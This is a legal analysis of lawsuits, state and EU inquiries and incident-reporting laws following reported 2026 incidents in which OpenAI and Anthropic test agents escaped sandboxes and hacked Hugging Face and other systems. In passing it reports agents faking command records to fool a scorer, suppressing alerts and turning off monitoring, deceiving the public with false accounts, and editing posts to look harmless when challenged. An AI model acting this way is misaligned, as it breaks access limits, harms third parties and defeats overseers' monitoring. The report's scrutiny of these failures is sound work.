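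The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) has a headline about a demand for $100 million, although its text describes computing power. It also summarises a CNN interview in which Delangue explained why he would not sue. He said Hugging Face had about 200 staff and neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, and he thought cooperation mattered more. He still called the attack a crime and said that existing law should hold companies responsible.

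Nvidia may end up deciding whether Hugging Face sues, because it announced in September that it was buying the company for $13 billion. Nvidia could afford a long case, but Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI among its major customers, which gives it a reason to avoid one. Hugging Face has three years to sue under CDAFA, a year longer than under the CFAA.

### The multistate letter and Alabama's subpoena

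State officials acted first. On 4 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general released a letter, dated the day before, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions by its agents, notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Staff complaints could be the most valuable to a claimant, because they might show who understood the danger in May and June.

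The letter has a legal effect even though it is not a court order. An American company generally has to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and after 4 August OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect one. If staff then deleted messages, a judge could penalise the company or let a jury assume that the messages were damaging.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it controlled the tests. They could not enforce that demand by letter. Complying would have reduced the risk to outsiders but left OpenAI knowing less about what its next model could do.

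Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols, records of how its models behaved and information about the damage from the hack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it would give the authorities a technical report, which it published two days later. Marshall is investigating possible breaches of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). A consumer-protection inquiry can examine what OpenAI told the public, so it can begin without first identifying an Alabama resident whose data the agents took.

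### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business acts that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of these. An act is unlawful if it breaks another law, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any statute. California courts have not settled on a test for unfairness. Some weigh the conduct's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy that legislators have already adopted. A statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it.

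A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people. A defendant can create a public nuisance through carelessness.

Neither theory requires proof that a person intended the intrusion, which is the main obstacle under the CFAA. A state can also use both without having lost anything itself, so the economic loss rule does not block its claims. But neither suits a victim who wants compensation. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions and restitution but not damages. Restitution returns money that the defendant took, and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face will probably have to pay for its own clean-up even if California wins everything it has asked for.

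### The LASST lawsuit

LASST, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC called it apparently the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. LASST mainly argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating CDAFA. To succeed on this argument, LASST must prove that the access was knowing, as CDAFA requires.

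Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges knowledge in two ways. LASST claims that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

The first argument conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's view that an AI agent is a tool, although that decision does not bind California's courts on California law. The second needs evidence of what people believed and did. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. OpenAI's staff misjudged the warning of 27 June, but no public evidence shows that they deliberately avoided finding out more. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give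 agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those decisions made an escape more likely, but they do not show that anyone knew of one.

LASST's unfairness claim may last longer because it does not depend on knowledge of the access. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

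LASST was not hacked, so it also has to show that it is entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the conduct. LASST says the intrusion forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators, civil society and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

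This is a respectable argument in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue over an insurer's policy because the association's staff had spent time helping doctors respond to it. The policy threatened the association's existing mission, and the staff had not spent that time preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that warning regulators about AI is LASST's normal work, or that a legal group's research into the hack was preparation for suing. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court refused to let medical groups create standing by spending money to oppose a drug's approval, which helps explain why LASST went to a state court.

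The order LASST wants might not have prevented the July attack. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. LASST also wants the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That ban could cover how OpenAI runs its tests, but a judge would have to make it far more specific before anyone could enforce it. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

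### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea of AI running amok. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could break out of. He attributes those choices to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

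California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as well as software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. In June, they allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These wider allegations help California present the problem as a business practice, whereas OpenAI describes the July attack as the result of a rare combination of causes.

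In its deception claim, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. The state says OpenAI in fact broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has conceded part of this, admitting that it did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

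OpenAI will probably argue about the exact wording of its statements. A general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague to deceive anyone, and a true statement about ChatGPT's safeguards does not become false because a research model lacked them. California has a stronger case where OpenAI described its testing in specific terms before July. The October report helps California less, because OpenAI disclosed a weakness in it.

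#### The 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. A defendant's own statement is usually admissible against it, so the state may not need to prove the number from logs.

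It is unclear what the figure of 80 covers. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta did not make this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Some of the 80 may have stayed inside OpenAI's own network, as the takeover of Artifactory in June did.

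Other counts vary widely. In its September motion, Florida put the number of hacks by OpenAI's agents at several dozen, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also said that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents misbehaving, such as by bypassing guardrails or hijacking websites, according to the National Law Review (2026). Until OpenAI says what it counts as a loss of control and how many cases affected outsiders, nobody can use the figure of 80 to estimate how often its tests cause harm.

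#### The obstruction allegation

California also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR also reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

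The obstruction allegation mainly supports the state's argument that only a court can find out how large the problem is. It is not one of the state's two legal claims. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and it did at least provide the figure of more than 80. The subpoena that IBTimes UK describes dates from October, so OpenAI can also argue that it had at most a few weeks to respond before the state sued. The lawsuit lets California seek the documents through discovery, where a judge can penalise OpenAI for refusing to produce them.

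#### What California could win

California wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties for both defendants would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. OpenAI's safety statements could expose it to far larger penalties if they were misleading, because courts can count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. An injunction could cost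 OpenAI even more if it delayed the training of new models.

When the case became public, OpenAI had responded only through the press. A defendant in California normally has 30 days from service to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### How well public nuisance fits

Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases in other industries. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. The government did not have to prove that they intended to harm anyone. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

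California's case avoids the problem of control because OpenAI ran the agents on its own machines and could switch them off. It never sold the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In that respect, a test environment that fails to contain its agents is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory polluting a river, than lead paint or opioids are.

An injury to the public is harder to show. Many individual claims for trespass do not necessarily amount to a public nuisance, and the known intrusions affected different organisations at different times. Hugging Face has 18 million individual users, according to Fortune, but the agents are known to have accessed the data of only a few. California therefore relies on the threat to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. A court can act against threatened harm, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely.

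OpenAI's own reports weaken any argument that it has dealt with the danger by strengthening its safeguards since July. In September, two months after the attack, an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in a training sandbox, and OpenAI paused all training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. Although the pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop, the July repairs had not been enough to prevent the incident.

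A court also has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. California describes the conduct as unsafe testing, which has almost no value. OpenAI would rather defend the value of testing as a whole. California's description fits the order it is seeking, which would let tests continue under better controls.

OpenAI's main public reply is that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence to liability, because prosecutors may generally choose whom to sue first, and a company does not escape responsibility because its competitors have similar failings. The reply may also help California prove foreseeability, since OpenAI could have guarded against a danger that every lab has recognised. The argument is stronger when a judge decides what to order, because strict controls on OpenAI alone would leave the public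 exposed to other developers' agents and might move research to a company with worse safeguards.

### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's September filing is a motion in a lawsuit that Attorney General James Uthmeier started on 1 June. Court records listed it as such, and it was still pending on 12 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Some reports treated the filing as a new lawsuit, including the National Law Review, which counted it as the second suit over the hacks. The Florida Attorney General's original *Complaint* (2026), filed before the attack on Hugging Face, concerns ChatGPT's alleged part in shootings, suicides and harm to children, and names Altman personally.

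OpenAI had already tried to move the case to federal court. Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports.

Uthmeier wants the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval while the case continues. He also wants limits on ChatGPT, including a ban on offering it to minors in Florida. He cites calls by Altman and others for governments to act: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry.

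The limits on ChatGPT follow from the June complaint, but the request about new models does not, because an agent's break-in at Hugging Face proves little about whether a chatbot misled a Florida teenager. Tom's Hardware also notes that the statute behind the motion provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in California. The judge could grant the limits on ChatGPT and refuse the rest.

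In October eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Those cases are not about the intrusions either, but the states are asking the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

### The lawsuit against five developers

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The lawsuit names all five developers, so OpenAI cannot say that it was singled out. Much like LASST, the groups claim standing by saying that they had to divert resources from planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

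The plaintiffs argue that the developers violate California's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised computer access. They cite AB 316 to stop the developers blaming the AI. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best. Meta declined to comment, and the other four developers had not responded when the suit became public.

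Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own executives. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Such statements make it hard for a developer to deny that it foresaw serious harm, but they do not show that the next model will cause it. A judge will want more than a general estimate before ordering five companies to stop their main work.

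The intrusions support a narrower order better than they support the ban. They show that developers failed to contain tests, and a court could address that failure by requiring disconnected networks and live monitoring. The ban would also cover a model that a developer trained and tested in complete isolation.

California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators, and the five developers will probably ask the court to do so. The ban would also be hard to apply, because a new model can be better than the last one at mathematics but worse at hacking, and the court would have to decide whether that makes it more capable.

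## Duties to report incidents to regulators and victims

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on 20 July, and Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems its models had entered on 27 July. Probably no law required either company to do so. Three American states and the EU require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials, but their definitions of such incidents may not cover a break-in during a test. Data-breach laws cover more incidents, but they place most of the duty to report on the hacked organisation.

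### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier developers are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

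New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Delaying a formal finding therefore doesn't give a developer more time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, sets the same deadline and requires a report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

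All three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
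- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

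OpenAI's agents did both of those things at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and nothing public suggests a loss near $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. The fact that the agents were taking a test would not by itself excuse OpenAI from reporting it, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking.

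A regulator would still have to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Some agents faked command records, which might count because the fakes were apparently meant to fool a scorer that OpenAI relied on. However, OpenAI denies that any fakes it observed affected its monitoring. The agents OpenAI described in October, which could suppress alerts while doing internal work, might fit the definition better if any used deception to suppress them.

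The other incidents fit the definition less closely. In the Irregular exercises, Anthropic's models attacked third parties but did not deceive Anthropic. In AISI's test, the model used false accounts to deceive members of the public, a kind of deception the definition does not cover.

The duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, even when somebody else runs the test, so neither Irregular nor AISI would have had to report anyway. Members of the public may file reports, so an affected organisation could report an incident itself. But none of the three laws requires the developer to tell that organisation anything.

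California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions for failing to. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and both the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law expressly give victims no right to sue over a violation.

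Large developers may be more exposed to penalties under other parts of the same laws. They must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A company that monitored less closely than it promised in its framework could face a penalty even if the resulting intrusion was too small to report.

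### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* lists among their duties assessing and reducing risks from developing the models, documenting safety tests and reporting serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

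- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify under the third item, because the agents copied users' private files and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. It might also qualify as harm to property, although, as in a negligence claim, there is a dispute over whether corrupted data and compromised servers count.

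Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

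These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can now demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and is adding 38 people to its AI Office.

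The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its powers end with fines. He understates those powers a little, but his practical point is fair, since a model may remain available online whatever the Commission requests.

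Timing may also protect the developers. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's known intrusions all took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, and a company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on weaknesses that continued after that date. OpenAI's training-sandbox incident in September would support that case.

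### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that ExploitGym was a laboratory test, and that an accidental escape did not turn it into a test in real-world conditions.

The Commission has suggested two ways around this. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market. According to Punto Informatico, an official told reporters in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

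The first argument has some support in the Act's recitals, the explanatory text that courts use to interpret it. Under these, the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. This implies some internal uses are covered, and an agent that copies a stranger's private file has arguably affected that person's rights. The second argument fits the text less well, because the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a company does not decide to do that when its model escapes.

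Article 55 may offer a better argument than either. It requires providers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the inquiry made a similar argument in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could reply that an express exemption overrides an inference from one word.

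The dispute also matters less for models that a company was already selling in the EU when a test went wrong, because the company can't easily call that test pre-release research. OpenAI's claim to the exemption is strongest for its unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the EU would need to update the law if the exemption covers escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody should read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is a good reason to amend the Act if necessary, but a court deciding on a fine of several hundred million euros would probably want clearer wording.

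### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them after the hacking incidents. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and explains that those 30 or so concerned copyright and training data, so the figure does not count companies under inquiry for hacking. A separate set of requests, sent to companies that the Commission did not name, covered safety and security.

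In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, and also wants to know how each company has changed its risk assessments. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 4 December it had not announced proceedings or fined either company.

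### Data-breach law and the hacked company's customers

Suppose an agent enters a small software company's database during a test and copies its customers' records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the duty to report falls on the software company because it is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The company must notify its data-protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to the customers is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay.

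If the software company only stores the records for another business, it is a "processor" and must tell that business, the "controller", about the breach. The controller then has its own 72 hours to notify the regulator. Hugging Face is probably the controller of its users' account details and a processor for many of the datasets they upload. The UK has kept nearly identical rules.

The developer may acquire duties of its own. Some of the personal data that Anthropic's agents took may have ended up in the records of the test. A developer that keeps such records for an investigation is deciding how to use the personal data in them, so if the GDPR applies, the developer would probably become a controller of those copies and need a lawful reason to keep them. It is less clear that the developer would have to report the original intrusion, since the security that failed was mainly somebody else's.

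American states also put the duty on the organisation that owns the data. California gives it 30 days to tell affected residents, starting when it discovers the breach or learns of it from somebody else. Under California law, an organisation that only holds the data for its owner must tell the owner immediately. New York also has a 30-day limit for telling affected residents.

California's law covers a narrower range of data than the GDPR does. It applies to a name combined with something sensitive, such as a social security number or medical information, or to a username or email address with the password that opens the account. Without passwords, the email addresses that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded would not require notice in California, although they are personal data under the GDPR.

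Breach notification laws work badly when the victim has not noticed the intrusion, because the organisation that has to notify doesn't know about it and the developer that does may have no statutory duty to report it. American tort law can require someone who has created a danger, even innocently, to take reasonable steps to stop it, but that rule mainly concerns physical harm. A developer that stayed silent while stolen passwords still worked would still increase the loss, and a claimant would cite the delay as further carelessness.

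### The deadlines applied to July 2026

The table treats every incident as reportable, which is doubtful under several of the laws. For OpenAI, time runs from 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. For Anthropic, it runs from 24 July, by which time the company had identified its first three incidents. In the two breach-law rows, time runs instead from when the victims knew of the incidents. Hugging Face knew by 16 July at the latest, so the table uses that date.

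| Event or rule | In force in July 2026? | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual notice to victims** | – | 20 July | 27 July; one organisation reached later |
| **Actual publication** | – | 21 July | 30 July |
| California SB 53, 15 days | Yes | 4 August | 8 August |
| New York RAISE Act, 72 hours | **No**, from 1 January 2027 | 23 July | 27 July |
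| Illinois SB 315, 72 hours | **No**, from 1 January 2027 | 23 July | 27 July |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cyber breach | Yes, but voluntary; no fines before 2 August | 25 July | 29 July |
| GDPR, 72 hours (the victim's duty) | Yes | 19 July at the latest | 30 July for those told on 27 July |
| California breach law, 30 days (the victim's duty) | Yes | 15 August at the latest | 26 August for those told on 27 July |

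OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within every deadline that would apply to a developer. But none of these deadlines would have made it find the attack sooner, because each starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

Anthropic saw the first suspicious transcripts on Thursday 23 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. If a regulator decided that Anthropic had enough facts on the Thursday, a 72-hour limit would have expired on Sunday 26 July. Anthropic briefed the Commission before it published on 30 July, but the public record does not show whether it did so by 29 July.

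Any 72-hour GDPR reporting deadline for Hugging Face expired before OpenAI told it who the intruder was. A company can't delay reporting a breach until it has identified the attacker. For the organisations that Anthropic told on 27 July, the deadline would have expired on the day Anthropic published, so they had very little time to investigate before the news came out.

Nobody outside the companies and the state can check whether either company filed a report under SB 53, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's first anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

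### Disclosure, evidence and privilege

A developer that reports an incident also creates evidence for anyone who sues it. The three state laws add to this problem because the report they provide for includes the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer relying on the deception category would in effect have to write that its model had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. In a doubtful case, a lawyer would be reluctant to let a client sign that. The public-records exemptions stop a claimant from requesting the report from the state, but they do not by themselves stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

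Developers can reduce the danger by notifying victims of an incident separately from explaining why the model behaved as it did. A victim needs to know quickly which systems the agent entered, which passwords it took and when, but does not need the explanation. Anthropic gave one in July and withdrew much of it in September, so a claimant can now show a jury both versions. The state laws allow developers to amend a report, and the GDPR lets organisations supply details in stages, so neither requires a full explanation at the start.

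In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer's memo to the company's lawyer may be privileged, but the engineer can still be required to testify about what happened on 27 June. Logs and transcripts that the company would have kept anyway are not privileged.

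Investigators' reports are the hardest to protect from disclosure. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach at the bank, although lawyers had commissioned it. Mandiant already worked for the bank, which would have needed a similar report without any lawsuit and had shared this one with regulators and about 50 employees. In 2015, however, a court protected most of the retailer Target's documents because Target had run two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and a separate one to inform its lawyers.

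CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's lawyers resembles Target's second investigation. But OpenAI has also used CrowdStrike's checks to support its public account, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI can't rely on the conclusions while withholding the work behind them. Privilege is unlikely to cover METR's reviews, because METR is an independent reviewer and publishes its findings. Its independence makes the reviews more credible, but a claimant may be able to demand METR's notes.

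The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also notes that an agent can alter the evidence. AISI's agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless after a human reviewer challenged it. AISI also had only summaries of the model's reasoning, which it warns may be less faithful than the original. The firm advises companies to pick one important agent task and check whether they could reconstruct it from records alone, and which records would still exist after 90 days. Better records also help claimants, but without them a developer could not show that it had acted carefully or that someone else was at fault.

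Concealing an incident can itself be a crime. Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, hid a 2016 data breach from federal regulators who were already investigating the company. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a felony. If no person had the criminal intent a felony requires, a developer that hid an agent's intrusion might not be concealing a felony, but hiding it from an official inquiry could still be obstruction.

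Legislators could make disclosure less legally risky without hiding what happened. In American aviation, claimants seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators gather. The three state AI laws contain no similar rule for incident reports.

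## Liability of companies and people who run agents in ordinary use

Most agents write code, operate a browser, or run errands for someone whose passwords and money they can use, and never take part in a cyber evaluation. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) notes that the cases under review at OpenAI and Anthropic include some from real-world use. The total, in the tens of thousands, also includes failed attempts, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm.

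When an agent harms someone in ordinary use, the injured party can bring a claim against the deployer or user as well as the developer. The deployer chose the task and gave the agent the passwords, but usually had no way to examine the model.

### Attributing an agent's acts

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because agency law requires both the agent and the party it acts for to be legal persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody expected, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed.

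Treating an AI agent as equipment rather than as an employee can leave its user worse off in contract than an employer would be. If a clerk with no authority to buy a lorry orders one, the employer can sometimes refuse it by showing that the seller had no good reason to think the clerk had authority. A company can't easily make that argument about its own software. In tort, the user is often better off. An employer would be vicariously liable for the clerk's carelessness, whereas the owner of faulty equipment usually pays only if some person was careless.

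Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14 allows "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, to make contracts with each other or with people. The contract can be valid even if nobody knew about it at the time. According to the Act's official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from the way people programmed and used the machine.

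Suppose a bakery's agent orders 1,000 sacks of flour instead of 100, and the mill's software accepts. Under section 14, the bakery can't escape the contract merely because no person at the bakery saw the order. It could still argue that the mill should have noticed the mistake, since the Act leaves such questions largely to ordinary contract law. Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by their own agent.

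The drafters mainly had simple programs in mind, though their comments leave courts free to adapt if software becomes autonomous. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but is less useful for an agent that decides for itself what to order.

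Consumers have a similar problem with payments. American law caps a cardholder's liability at $50 when someone uses their credit card without authority. A shopper who gave an agent the card and told it to buy shoes will struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorised if the agent buys the wrong pair. The shopper has a much stronger argument if a thief took control of the agent.

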